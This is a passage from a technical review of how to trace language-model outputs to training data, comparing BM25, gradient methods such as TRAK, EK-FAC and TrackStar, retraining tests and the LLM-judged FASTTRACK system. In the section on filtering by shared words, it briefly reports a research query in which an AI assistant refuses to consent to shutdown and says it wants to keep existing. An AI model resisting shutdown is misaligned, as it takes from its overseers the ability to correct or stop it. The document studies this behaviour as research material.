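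On CATT, the factor for the whole document does a different kind of harm by favoring distractors. When the collection contains distractors, the factor averages about 0.008 for correct documents but between 0.17 and 0.20 for distractors, which the models predict less well. TRAK therefore gives a distractor over twenty times the weight of a correct document, and it ranked a distractor first for every query. Removing the factor raised TRAK's recall from 0.01 to 0.85 with one document per fact, but recall stayed at zero with 50 documents per fact.

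### What the corrections leave unexplained

Yu and colleagues also tried log-odds gradients on the real facts of FTRACE-TREx. They chose 50 facts with a total of 11,522 annotated proponents and had each method select the same number of examples from the full training set of 1.56 million. The table shows the average share of a fact's annotated proponents that each selection contained.

| Method | As published | With log-odds |
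|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 8% | 17% |
| TRAK | 13% | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 27% |
| BM25 | 76% | n/a |

For TRAK, the change was to remove the confidence factor. Scoring only the top ten tokens improved the other two methods by at most one percentage point, perhaps because these examples are single sentences and the loss covers only the missing answer.

Log-odds gradients found up to about twice as many of the annotated proponents, so saturation does seem to make gradient methods miss some fact-stating examples in realistic text. But BM25 still found nearly three times as many as the best gradient method. On the larger T-REx test, TrackStar also scored well below BM25, even with its corrections for gradient size and shared templates.

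Some of the remaining gap may be noise that a better method could remove. None of the gradient methods in the table above used unit normalisation or the mixed matrix, and TrackStar did not use log-odds gradients. The rest of the gap may come from the answer keys, which exclude influential examples that don't state the fact, rather than from attribution errors.

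## Tests that remove documents or train on them again

The benchmarks so far mostly score methods against lists of documents that state a fact, so a method can do well without finding any document that affected the model. To measure influence, researchers have to change what the model trains on and see how its answers change. A remove-and-retrain test deletes a method's top-ranked documents, retrains the model from scratch without them, and measures how much accuracy drops. A tail-patch test trains the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and measures how much more probable the right answer becomes.

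If gradient methods lose to BM25 only because they measure influence rather than support, they should beat it on both tests. On each test, at least one gradient method does, but others do not. The retraining evidence comes mainly from two experiments on 50 facts each, and their results for TRAK conflict.

### Deleting the documents that each method chose

Park and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on FTRACE-TREx. They picked 50 facts that mT5-small got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact they took TRAK's 500 highest-ranked training examples, then deleted all of these examples from the training set. They made a second reduced set by doing the same with BM25's rankings, and a third by deleting every annotated proponent of the 50 facts. Then they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on each reduced set and averaged the results over eight models.

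| Examples deleted | Number deleted | Loss of accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's highest-ranked | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25's highest-ranked | 18,146 | 10 points |
| All annotated proponents | 10,780 | 12 points |

Each deletion removed only about 1% of the 1.56 million examples. Deleting TRAK's choices did about three times as much damage as deleting the annotated proponents. This is surprising because deleting the annotated proponents left no example that the answer key lists as stating any of the facts, and TRAK had scored far below BM25 at finding those proponents. The annotated set was smaller than the other two, but BM25's set was slightly larger than TRAK's, so the number of deletions can't explain why deleting TRAK's choices did more damage than deleting BM25's.

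Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low score is due to the benchmark rather than a flaw in TRAK. They distinguish fact tracing, which is finding a source that supports what the model wrote, from behavior tracing, which is finding the sources that caused the model to write it. A search engine can do fact tracing without access to the model, but the sources that caused an output could differ between two models trained on the same documents.

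They found a similar pattern in a model that matches images with captions. They deleted the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest for an image and its caption, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained the model. The similarity it assigned to the pair fell by 0.36. Deleting the 400 examples most similar to the pair lowered it by only 0.11, so resemblance was a poor guide to influence there too. Deleting the examples that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect, so using gradients did not guarantee a better result.

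### The 2026 repetition

Yu and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment with the same benchmark and model but used their own 50 facts. The answer key lists 11,522 examples for these facts, an average of at least 230 per fact. For each method, the researchers deleted exactly 11,522 examples. To spread the deletions evenly, they went through the facts in turn, deleting the next-ranked example for each, until they reached the limit. They also tried limits of 2,000 and 5,000.

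The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, plus or minus one standard error. The last column gives the loss on other facts with the same relations. For example, if one of the 50 facts is about which instrument someone plays, these include facts about which instruments other people play.

| Documents deleted | 2,000 deleted | 5,000 deleted | 11,522 deleted | Other facts, same relations (11,522 deleted) |
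|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated proponents | 4 | 4 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 3 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 | 15 ± 5 | 2.4 |
| Dot product, as published | 3 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 3.1 |
| Dot product, log-odds | 8 ± 2 | 22 ± 2 | 22 ± 3 | 8.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 9 ± 3 | 10 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 ± 3 | 28 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 ± 2 | 28 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 15.3 |
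| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 20 ± 3 | 32 ± 3 | 46 ± 3 | 13.9 |

The result for the annotated proponents held up. Models retrained on the full data answered 86% of the 50 queries correctly on average, and deleting every annotated proponent lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The models still answered about three quarters of the queries correctly without any of the examples listed in the key as stating those facts. Deleting the examples chosen by the best version of EK-FAC lowered accuracy five times as much, even though it left an average of 72% of each fact's annotated proponents in place.

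The claim that TRAK finds more influential documents than BM25 did not hold up. With TRAK as published, the model lost 8 points at the largest limit, compared with 15 for BM25. This doesn't show that BM25 found more influential documents, because the gap is small relative to the errors and TRAK was slightly ahead at the two smaller limits. TRAK clearly beat BM25 only when Yu and colleagues dropped its confidence factor and used plain log-odds gradients. The dot product also needed log-odds gradients to beat BM25. Of the three gradient methods, only EK-FAC clearly beat BM25 in its published form.

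The protocols of the two experiments differ in several ways:

- Park and colleagues averaged TRAK's scores over ten models, each trained on a random part of the data. Yu and colleagues used one model.
- Yu and colleagues left the formatting tokens, which are the same in every answer, out of the loss.
- Park and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy from 100%, the original model's score on facts selected because it got them right. Yu and colleagues measured it from new models trained on all the data.
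- Park and colleagues deleted each fact's top 500 examples, so the total depended on how much the lists overlapped. Yu and colleagues fixed the total.

The number of models seems the most likely reason for TRAK's different results. In one of Park and colleagues' tests on images, TRAK's predictions of how retrained models would behave correlated with the actual outcomes at about 0.1 when the scores came from one model and about 0.5 when they came from 100. Averaging may also reduce the effect of the confidence factor, which gives little weight to documents that the model predicts well. If each model trains on only part of the data, some models will not have seen a given document and will predict it less confidently, so the document's average factor will be farther from zero. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

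Some of the drop in the earlier figures may come from retraining itself, because a model trained again from a different random start gets some of the selected facts wrong even if nothing has been deleted. Yu and colleagues found that retraining alone caused a 14-point drop. In Park and colleagues' experiment, it can't have caused a drop of much more than 10 points, because that was the entire drop after deleting BM25's choices. But it could account for nearly all of that drop, and of the drop after deleting the annotated proponents. The effect of deleting TRAK's choices would then shrink from 34 points to about 24, which is still large.

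### How precise the BM25 figures are

Yu and colleagues retrained eight models for each gradient method, but only three for BM25 and three for the annotated proponents at the largest limit. At the smaller limits they retrained two models for each, except at 2,000, where they retrained only one for the annotated proponents. With three models, a standard error of 5 points gives a 95% confidence interval from below zero to about 36 points. That range includes EK-FAC's published result of 30, but not the 44 and 46 it reached with log-odds gradients.

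The comparison is more convincing when the three limits are taken together. Deleting the documents chosen by EK-FAC as published lowered the model's score by 13, 25 and 30 points, while deleting those chosen by BM25 lowered it by 3, 5 and 15. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap in the same direction all three times, although the results are not independent, because the smaller sets of deletions overlap with the larger ones and the tests share the same facts.

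The standard errors reflect differences between training runs but not the choice of these 50 facts, which is another source of uncertainty. Each fact counts for two percentage points, so BM25's loss of 15 points amounts to seven or eight facts. A different 50 could easily change any of these figures by several points, and training more models on the same facts would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Damage to related facts

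Deleting documents can make a model worse at a whole class of questions rather than removing the source of one answer. Suppose a method selects sentences about many other pianists as the documents behind "Kenneth Leighton plays piano". Training without them would make "piano" a less likely answer to any question about what somebody plays. The sentences influenced the answer about Leighton but contain no information about him.

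Yu and colleagues checked for this with 5,797 other facts that the model learned in fine-tuning and that share a relation with one of the 50. Deleting the documents EK-FAC chose using log-odds gradients also lowered accuracy on these facts, by about 14 or 15 points, while deleting the documents BM25 chose lowered it by only 2.4. On facts with other relations, no deletion changed accuracy by more than 4 points. The documents the gradient methods chose therefore include some that taught the model what kind of answer a relation takes.

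Subtracting the loss on the related facts crudely isolates the damage to the traced ones. EK-FAC's best version still leads with 32 points, followed by TRAK with log-odds gradients at 28 and EK-FAC as published at 19. The dot product with log-odds gradients has 14 points left and BM25 has 13, so most of the dot product's apparent advantage over BM25 disappears.

Whether to subtract depends on the purpose. The sentences about other pianists were part of the cause of the model's answer, so they should count when explaining why the model gave it, but they are a distraction when looking for the source of a particular claim about Leighton.

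### One more training step

Retraining is practical when it means fine-tuning a 300-million-parameter model, but Chang and colleagues judged it infeasible for their 8-billion-parameter model and used the tail-patch test instead. They started from the finished model, kept the training settings unchanged, and took one training step on a single retrieved document. They then measured the change in the probability of the correct answer and averaged it over each method's top ten documents for all 5,415 facts.

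| Documents retrieved by | T-REx sentences | C4 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | +0.52% | n/a |
| BM25 | +0.41% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | +0.31% | +0.54% |
| Gradient cosine | +0.71% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | +0.90% | +2.11% |

This reverses the order on the answer keys, where BM25 and Gecko were far ahead. A document chosen by TrackStar raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as one chosen by BM25, and more than an annotated sentence stating the fact did. TrackStar also beat BM25 on two other sets of prompts. When Chang and colleagues used only each method's top-ranked document, the effects were larger but the ratio was similar, at +1.90% for TrackStar and +0.81% for BM25.

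The C4 column measures how much the model would improve if trained again on a document from its training data. The T-REx column measures the improvement from text that may be new to the model, because the T-REx sentences were not a separate part of that data. Neither column measures how much the model had learned from a document earlier in training.

### Whether the test favors gradient methods

The test measures the effect of one training step on the finished model. Gradient dot products approximate that effect, and TrackStar's score is a refined dot product computed from the same model. TrackStar should therefore do well on the test whether or not it can identify the documents that shaped the model over two passes through C4.

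The test is only partly circular, because the plain dot product did badly. It scored +0.35% on the T-REx sentences, below BM25, and even a version corrected with the optimiser's records scored only +0.04% on C4. Chang and colleagues argue that unit normalisation and the mixed matrix must therefore remove noise, since nothing in the tail-patch test obviously requires either. But normalisation may help for a less favourable reason. The optimiser, Adafactor, normally caps the size of an update, so a document with a very large gradient may change the model no more than an ordinary one. If the cap applied in this test, the test would favour methods that ignore gradient size, as TrackStar does.

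The test also works against documents from which the model has already learned. If the model confidently gives the right answer, a sentence stating the fact has little left to teach it. Chang and colleagues' results for facts that the model got right and wrong suggest that this matters:

| Documents retrieved by | Facts the model got right | Facts the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | +0.32% | +1.10% |
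| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

TrackStar's documents had 2.2 times the effect of the annotated sentences on facts that the model got right, but only 1.3 times the effect on facts that it got wrong. The annotated sentences' smaller effect may therefore come in part from testing them after the model had already learned the facts from other text. BM25's documents, however, had a little under half the effect of TrackStar's on both groups of facts.

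A gain from one step may also not carry over to longer training. Jiao and colleagues ran a related test of general ability rather than facts. They used several methods to select a tenth of a million web texts, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection for 200 steps, and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. One method chose texts by measuring the effect of a single training step on each, which is very close to choosing by tail-patch score. Its model averaged 50.36, compared with 50.26 for both BM25 and gradient cosine and 49.83 for random texts. Repeating a run could change the average by about 0.1, so measuring one-step effects directly gave hardly any advantage over word matching.

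*BM25 wins on a small model.* The tail-patch results also depend on the model, the text and the version of the method. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts, prompted it with a subject's name, and traced the whole sentence it produced. They took one training step on each method's top-ranked texts together and measured how much the sentence's probability rose or fell, as a percentage of its original value. For the top ten texts, the change was 57.0% for BM25 and 8.9% for TrackStar, compared with 8.8% for ten random texts.

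These percentages look large because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one step makes each of 20 tokens 5% more probable, the sentence becomes about 165% more probable. This measure may suit BM25 well, since a text that shares many words with the sentence can help predict many of its tokens. By contrast, the query in Chang and colleagues' test covers only a short answer. Berdoz and colleagues also left out TrackStar's mixed matrix, and their version scored no better than random, which suggests that it was not working properly in this setting.

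They also tested their own method, DABGO, which does use the model. It trains one copy of the model to make the sentence more probable and another to make it less probable, then finds the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. DABGO's top ten texts changed the probability by 77.7%, more than BM25's, although BM25's single best text had a larger effect than DABGO's. The experiment shows that a particular gradient method can do much worse than BM25 on a test of influence, but not that BM25 is the best way to find influential text.

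### How far retraining answers the objection

Retraining avoids the circularity because it measures accuracy after thousands of training steps rather than one. In such a test, removing the documents EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy more than removing those BM25 chose, so the tail-patch design does not fully explain the gradient methods' advantage on influence. But this result supports EK-FAC only on a small fine-tuned model, and does not confirm TrackStar's ranking of 365 million passages for a model trained from scratch. TRAK's mixed results also show that one gradient method's success does not guarantee another's.

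Berdoz and colleagues retrained models without the texts that DABGO, TrackStar and BM25 each chose. They used a collection of literary texts small enough to make retraining practical, and deleted up to 0.6% of it. Deleting DABGO's choices raised the loss on the generated text more than deleting any other method's. This agrees with DABGO's strong tail-patch scores on the same collection when several texts were used. But the test covered only four generated texts, and the collection mainly tests imitation of style.

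Repeating only part of a model's training takes less compute than retraining it from scratch. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with a model whose developers saved checkpoints and the order of the training data. The researcher picks facts that the model has learned by a certain checkpoint, finds matching documents among those it was trained on just before that checkpoint, and edits or replaces them. The researcher then resumes training from the previous checkpoint on the altered data and compares the result with the original model.

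Nadkarni and colleagues matched some documents by whether they mention both the subject and the answer, and others with retrieval methods. They conclude that such matching does not fully explain what a model has learned. Their conclusion agrees with the small losses from deleting BM25's choices in FTRACE-TREx. A weakness of the design for fact tracing is that the earlier checkpoint has already trained on a large amount of text, so a fact may survive the intervention because the model had partly learned it before.

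### Why documents that state a fact can matter so little

Earlier training probably explains much of the FTRACE-TREx result as well. mT5 had already trained on Wikipedia, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore have been close to the right answer before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on sentences about other people and places could then be enough for the model to produce that answer, by teaching it how to fill in the blanks and what kind of answer each relation takes.

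Deleting a fact's own sentences would leave nearly all of that practice in place, while deleting the text selected with EK-FAC would remove some of it. That would explain why the model also got worse at related facts. The way Yu and colleagues selected facts may have strengthened this effect. To avoid accidental successes, they drew their 50 facts from those the model already answered correctly halfway through fine-tuning, which may have favored facts that needed the least new learning.

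Repetition can also make each statement of a fact unimportant, but it alone can't explain why deleting all the annotated proponents causes only a small loss, since that removes all the listed copies together. Other copies would have to remain in mT5's original training data or among the training examples that the annotations missed. Indirect statements could also preserve the fact. For example, a sentence that says Obama was born in Honolulu may remain after every sentence that says he was born in Hawaii is deleted.

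The model may also have guessed the answer from the name and the relation. Chang and colleagues found many documents among TrackStar's results that could support such guesses.

### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues classified the top ten C4 passages that TrackStar retrieved for each fact. Most either entailed the fact or matched at least part of a name, and 62% contained at least part of the answer's name. Such a passage could make the model more likely to give that answer to any similar question.

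Partial matches to names were more common for rarer facts. One query was "Lars Johansson speaks the following language" (answer: "Swedish"). The top passage was a short family record about a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849, who married Sofia Johansdotter. It mentions neither Lars Johansson nor any language. But text full of Scandinavian names could strengthen a model's association between names like Johansson and Swedish, which would be enough for it to guess correctly.

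Other passages, like the one about the Dutch writer born in Amsterdam, support an answer through an extra step of reasoning, and a few are probably ranking errors.

Passages retrieved for the model's wrong answers also suggest that it was guessing. Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of the wrong answers to 1,592 queries. Only 7.1% of the retrieved passages entailed the wrong answer, and 28.5% of the queries had at least one passage that did. Many of those answers were right in another sense. For instance, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, which has a park of that name, but the benchmark's answer referred to the one in Australia. Partial matches were much more common, as one would expect if the model had combined a familiar name with a likely answer.

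These categories describe what TrackStar ranked highly, and nobody has retrained the model to confirm that each kind of passage mattered. The tail-patch scores show that the passages TrackStar retrieves have a larger effect on average, but that average includes passages that state the fact. Chang and colleagues do not report separate scores for passages that don't state it, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from passages like the one about Lars Johan Larsson.

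### Influence and support in larger models

A model that guesses from names should rely less on guessing as it learns more facts. Chang and colleagues' three models, from smallest to largest, answered 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of factual prompts correctly, and TrackStar's MRR rose with accuracy. This pattern is the basis for the suggestion that more capable models rely more on documents that state the fact.

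MRR compares TrackStar's ranking with the answer key, so it could also rise because larger models' gradients give better estimates of influence, even if the actual sources of influence stay the same. A more direct test would compare the tail-patch effects of annotated sentences and TrackStar's choices at each model size to see whether the gap closes. In the largest model, the effect was still much larger for TrackStar's choices (+0.90%) than for the annotated sentences (+0.52%).

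## Systems that shortlist documents before a closer check

BM25 is fast and good at finding documents that state a fact. Gradient methods are slow but, at their best, find documents with more influence on the model. A two-stage system tries to get the benefits of both kinds of method by using a fast one to shortlist documents from the whole corpus and a slower one to rerank or check them. The second stage can be a gradient method that estimates influence, or a language model that judges whether each document supports the fact.

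### What a shortlist saves

Yu and colleagues timed each method on CATT, their benchmark of invented functions and sorting rules. For 5,000 documents and 200 queries, BM25 took about six seconds on an ordinary CPU. On one A100 GPU, TRAK took 2.7 hours, TracIn 28 hours and EK-FAC 39 hours. Each GPU job also computed some related scores, so these times overstate how long a single method takes, but BM25 would still be far faster.

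Scoring documents takes up most of EK-FAC's running time. With 2,500 documents about functions, estimating the curvature took 174 of 1,286 minutes, and scoring took nearly all the rest. Each additional thousand documents adds about 7.7 hours. At that rate, one GPU would need about 320 years to score the 365 million passages in C4, but less than half a day for a shortlist of 1,000.

Chang and colleagues searched all of C4 without a shortlist. Their method, TrackStar, computes each passage's gradient once and stores it in compressed form, so a new query needs only its own gradient and a comparison with the stored ones. The index takes up 87 terabytes, and compressing the gradients loses some information. Unlike a BM25 index, the TrackStar index works for only one model, because further training changes the gradients.

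### Filtering by shared words

Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. They estimated that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars. A simple search would have to repeat this computation for every query, so they tried two ways to reduce the cost.

The first was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, the family of word-weighting formulas that includes BM25. Their version records only whether a token occurs in a training sequence, not how often. This makes BM25's frequency factor $(k_1+1)/(k_1+1)=1$ for every match, so a sequence's score is the sum of the rarity weights of the query tokens it contains. The formula has no length correction and needs none, because every sequence was 512 tokens long. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and ran EK-FAC on those.

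They warn that this filter biases the results. Two queries may have different influential sequences because of what the model learned, or only because the queries matched different words. The filter also hides cases where the model generalised from text that is related in meaning to the query but shares few words with it.

In one of their queries, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to go on existing. When they searched without a filter, the most influential sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model came from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind. The second most influential described a man close to death in a desert. Neither shares much wording with the query, so a lexical filter could miss both. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all repeated short phrases from the query but had little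 to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a government with no right to "continue existing". A lexical filter may therefore hide more of what influences a large model than a small one.

### Sharing one search among many queries

Their second approach, query batching, searches unfiltered text but avoids repeated computation. The gradient of a training sequence doesn't depend on the query, so they computed it once, compared it with the gradients of many queries and then discarded it.

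Holding all the query gradients in memory is difficult because each is about as large as the part of the model it covers. Grosse and colleagues replaced each matrix in a query's gradient with a rank-32 approximation, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, this reduces the number of stored entries from 100 million to 640,000. The approximation caused negligible error in the influence scores and let them keep hundreds of query gradients in memory.

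TrackStar instead stores the documents' gradients so that it can handle new queries later. With query batching, a query that arrives after the search has finished requires another pass through the text.

Grosse and colleagues also estimated how much work the filter saves. They used the distribution of influence scores in unfiltered text to calculate how many sequences they would have to search to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries, they would have to search about 5 million. The filter's top ten came from only 10,000, so shared wording is a useful guide to influence even though it misses some important documents.

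The later experiments covered at least 10 million unfiltered sequences. This was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some influential sequences too, but a sequence's wording did not affect whether it was missed.

Whether filtering or batched search takes less computation depends on the number of queries. Filtering requires 10,000 gradients per query, while a batched search of 5 million sequences uses the same gradients for every query. If the shortlists don't overlap, both need the same number of document gradients at 500 queries. Filtering therefore takes less computation for someone investigating a handful of predictions, but not for a benchmark with thousands.

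### FASTTRACK: a language model as judge

The second stage doesn't have to use gradients. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, built a system in which a language model reads the shortlisted examples and decides which ones support the query. The system prepares the corpus once, in three steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns each training example into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar examples, dividing large groups again until each has fewer than 100 examples.
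3. GPT-4 reads each cluster and labels it with five to ten keywords, mainly the names of people, places and other entities.

For each query, FASTTRACK then finds clusters whose keywords approximately match the query's words. GPT-4 reads the examples in those clusters, 15 at a time, and gives each a 1 if it supports the query or a 0 if it doesn't. FASTTRACK returns every example with a 1, without ranking them.

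Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 queries from FTRACE-TREx and a collection of 10,000 examples. They also used VitaminC, a dataset built from factual revisions to Wikipedia. Each revision provides two similar passages, one that supports a claim and one that refutes it, so a method that matches words or topics will tend to return both.

The scores are F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of returned examples that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of correct examples that are returned) as $2PR/(P+R)$. Methods that produce a ranking are scored at the cutoff that gives the best F1. The last row of the table shows what FASTTRACK would score if its judge made no mistakes.

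| Method | FTRACE-TREx F1 | Precision | Recall | VitaminC F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASTTRACK | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Model embeddings | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| TracIn | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| FASTTRACK, perfect judge | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

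FASTTRACK was also 33 times faster than TracIn on 100 queries. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the VitaminC collection to 100,000 passages, FASTTRACK's F1 fell only to 0.88, while BM25's fell to 0.53.

A VitaminC claim about the company Alloy Digital shows why a judge helps. The claim is that the company's network reaches more than 100 million unique visitors a month. BM25's first result gives a figure of over 221 million, which supports the claim, but its second gives over 95 million, which doesn't. The two passages have almost the same words, and BM25 can't compare the numbers.

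The gap on FTRACE-TREx is harder to interpret because BM25's precision and recall are calculated from its top 25 results, and no single cutoff suits every query. Those 25 results can't have a precision above 0.20 for a query with five correct examples, or a recall above 0.25 for a query with 100. FASTTRACK avoids this problem by returning as many examples as the judge accepts. BM25's top result was correct for 83% of queries, although this fell to 62% when Chen and colleagues paraphrased the queries.

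The instructions to the judge probably helped too. Some FTRACE-TREx queries are oddly worded, such as "Member of the Scottish Parliament is a legal term in Scotland". The prompt includes this example, with an instruction to count a sentence about somebody holding that office as support. The answer key follows the same convention, which an ordinary reader might not guess.

TracIn's score of 0.02 is weak evidence about gradient methods in general. Chen and colleagues used a single checkpoint from fine-tuning and counted every blanked version of a sentence as a separate correct example. TracIn often missed versions with a different blank because their gradients come from predicting different words. Akyürek and colleagues had avoided this problem by scoring whole sentences, and they got better results with earlier checkpoints. Chen and colleagues did not run TracIn on VitaminC because they could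 not easily turn its passages into comparable fill-in-the-blank examples.

GPT-4 wrongly rejected some texts and wrongly accepted others. It rejected a sentence about a premier of Taiwan for a query about the President of the Executive Yuan, apparently because it failed to match two titles for the same office. For a claim about the number of COVID-19 cases in Kerala by 14 March, it accepted reports of the count from two weeks later.

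Like BM25, FASTTRACK does not use the model whose prediction is being traced, and the VitaminC test involved no such model. FASTTRACK's high scores therefore show that it finds passages that support a claim, not passages that influenced a model. A passage that refutes a claim may also influence a model, since it trains the model on much the same words, but FASTTRACK is designed to reject it.

### The ceiling on recall

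The second stage can reject documents on the shortlist, but it can't recover those that the first stage missed. The recall of the whole system is therefore

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant documents on the shortlist}}{\text{all relevant documents}}\times\frac{\text{relevant documents kept}}{\text{relevant documents on the shortlist}}.$$

The share of supporting documents that reach the shortlist limits the recall of the whole system. For the 50 FTRACE-TREx facts that Yu and colleagues studied, BM25's selection contained an average of 76% of each fact's annotated proponents. Suppose 200 documents state a fact and the shortlist contains 152 of them. Even a perfect judge would miss the other 48, so recall could not exceed 76%. A judge that recognises 90% of the supporting documents in the shortlist would keep about 137, for a recall of 68%.

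FASTTRACK's shortlist limited its recall on FTRACE-TREx to at most 0.83, and its actual recall was 0.69, so each stage lost about a sixth of the correct examples it could have kept. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but recall could not exceed 0.83 without a better shortlist. Chen and colleagues found that the first stage can miss correct examples when they are a minority in their cluster, because the keywords may then describe only the other examples. They reduced this problem by combining three clusterings, which raised the limit from 0.65 to 0.83.

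A larger corpus can also lower the ceiling. On VitaminC, the ceiling fell from 1.00 with 10,000 passages to 0.95 with 100,000, and it may not stay near 0.95 with a web-sized corpus.

A shortlist that keeps most of the documents stating a fact may still lose most of the influence. In the FTRACE-TREx retraining test, deleting all of BM25's selection lowered accuracy by only 15 points. EK-FAC with log-odds gradients lowered it by 44 points, which it could hardly have done if it had been limited to BM25's selection. A longer shortlist would recover some of the influential documents, but not those that share no words with the query, because BM25 gives them a score of zero, the same as any irrelevant document.

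A shortlist based on word overlap is likely to miss some influential translations. Grosse and colleagues found that influence depends less on the language of the text in larger models than in smaller ones. A foreign-language passage about a named person might still share the name with an English query, but one on an abstract theme could share almost no tokens with it.

### How a shortlist can flatter a gradient method

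A lexical shortlist can make a gradient method seem better at finding support than it is. Every document near the top of BM25's ranking contains some of the query's distinctive words, so the gradient method may start with a shortlist in which many documents state the fact.

Suppose a shortlist has 100 documents and 40 of them support the fact. Ordering the shortlist at random would give an expected MRR of about 0.61, because a supporting document usually turns up in the first two or three places. A gradient method that reranks the list and scores 0.65 has therefore added very little, even though its score is much higher than TrackStar's 0.338 on the whole of C4.

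The shortlist also removes many of the documents that a gradient method would wrongly rank first. For a query about Cadillac, TrackStar ranked first a podcast advertisement that mentions neither Cadillac nor Detroit. A BM25 shortlist would almost certainly exclude it, so nobody using the combined system would see the error. TRAK scored respectably on small candidate sets but near zero on the full set of T-REx sentences, which shows that small sets can make a method look much better than it is on the full set. Those small sets were also more favorable than a real shortlist, because they included every correct example whether or not BM25 had found it.

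The first stage hides the gradient method's errors. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a supporting document, but it can mislead a researcher who treats the combined score as evidence about that method. A fair test would compare the reranked list with BM25's original order and with a random order, and would also test the gradient method without the shortlist. If scoring the whole corpus takes too much compute, scoring a random sample from outside the shortlist would at least show whether highly influential documents are common there.

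### Choosing a design for each purpose

Someone looking for where the training data states a claim needs documents that support it, so the second stage should be a judge that reads the shortlisted documents. Gradients would add computation without an obvious benefit. The first stage should err toward returning too many documents, perhaps by combining the top results from BM25 and a text-embedding method, because the judge can discard irrelevant documents but can't recover missing ones. This combination should help when the documents use different words from the query, though the FakeWiki tests suggest that embeddings can also fail on indirect questions.

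Explaining a prediction requires a method that uses the model and, if possible, searches without a lexical filter. A filter would exclude the possibility that the model generalised from text with different wording. TrackStar suits a fixed model that people will query repeatedly, and query batching suits a large set of queries known in advance. If only a filtered search is feasible, it can still compare the influence of documents that share the query's words, but it can't show that they mattered more than the rest of the corpus.

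The right design for choosing data to remove depends on the purpose of the removal. Removing a false or private statement from a corpus requires finding as many of the documents that contain it as possible, so the design for finding a source applies.

To stop a model from giving an answer, one has to remove the documents that influence it, and many of these may not state the fact. A BM25 shortlist followed by a gradient method is a poor choice here because it keeps only documents that both methods rank highly. It would make more sense to delete both the documents that a judge confirms as support and those that an unfiltered gradient search ranks highest. The retraining tests on FTRACE-TREx deleted these kinds of documents separately, so they don't show how much more deleting both would achieve. They do show that deleting the gradient methods' choices can also damage the model's knowledge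 of related facts, which would need testing after retraining.
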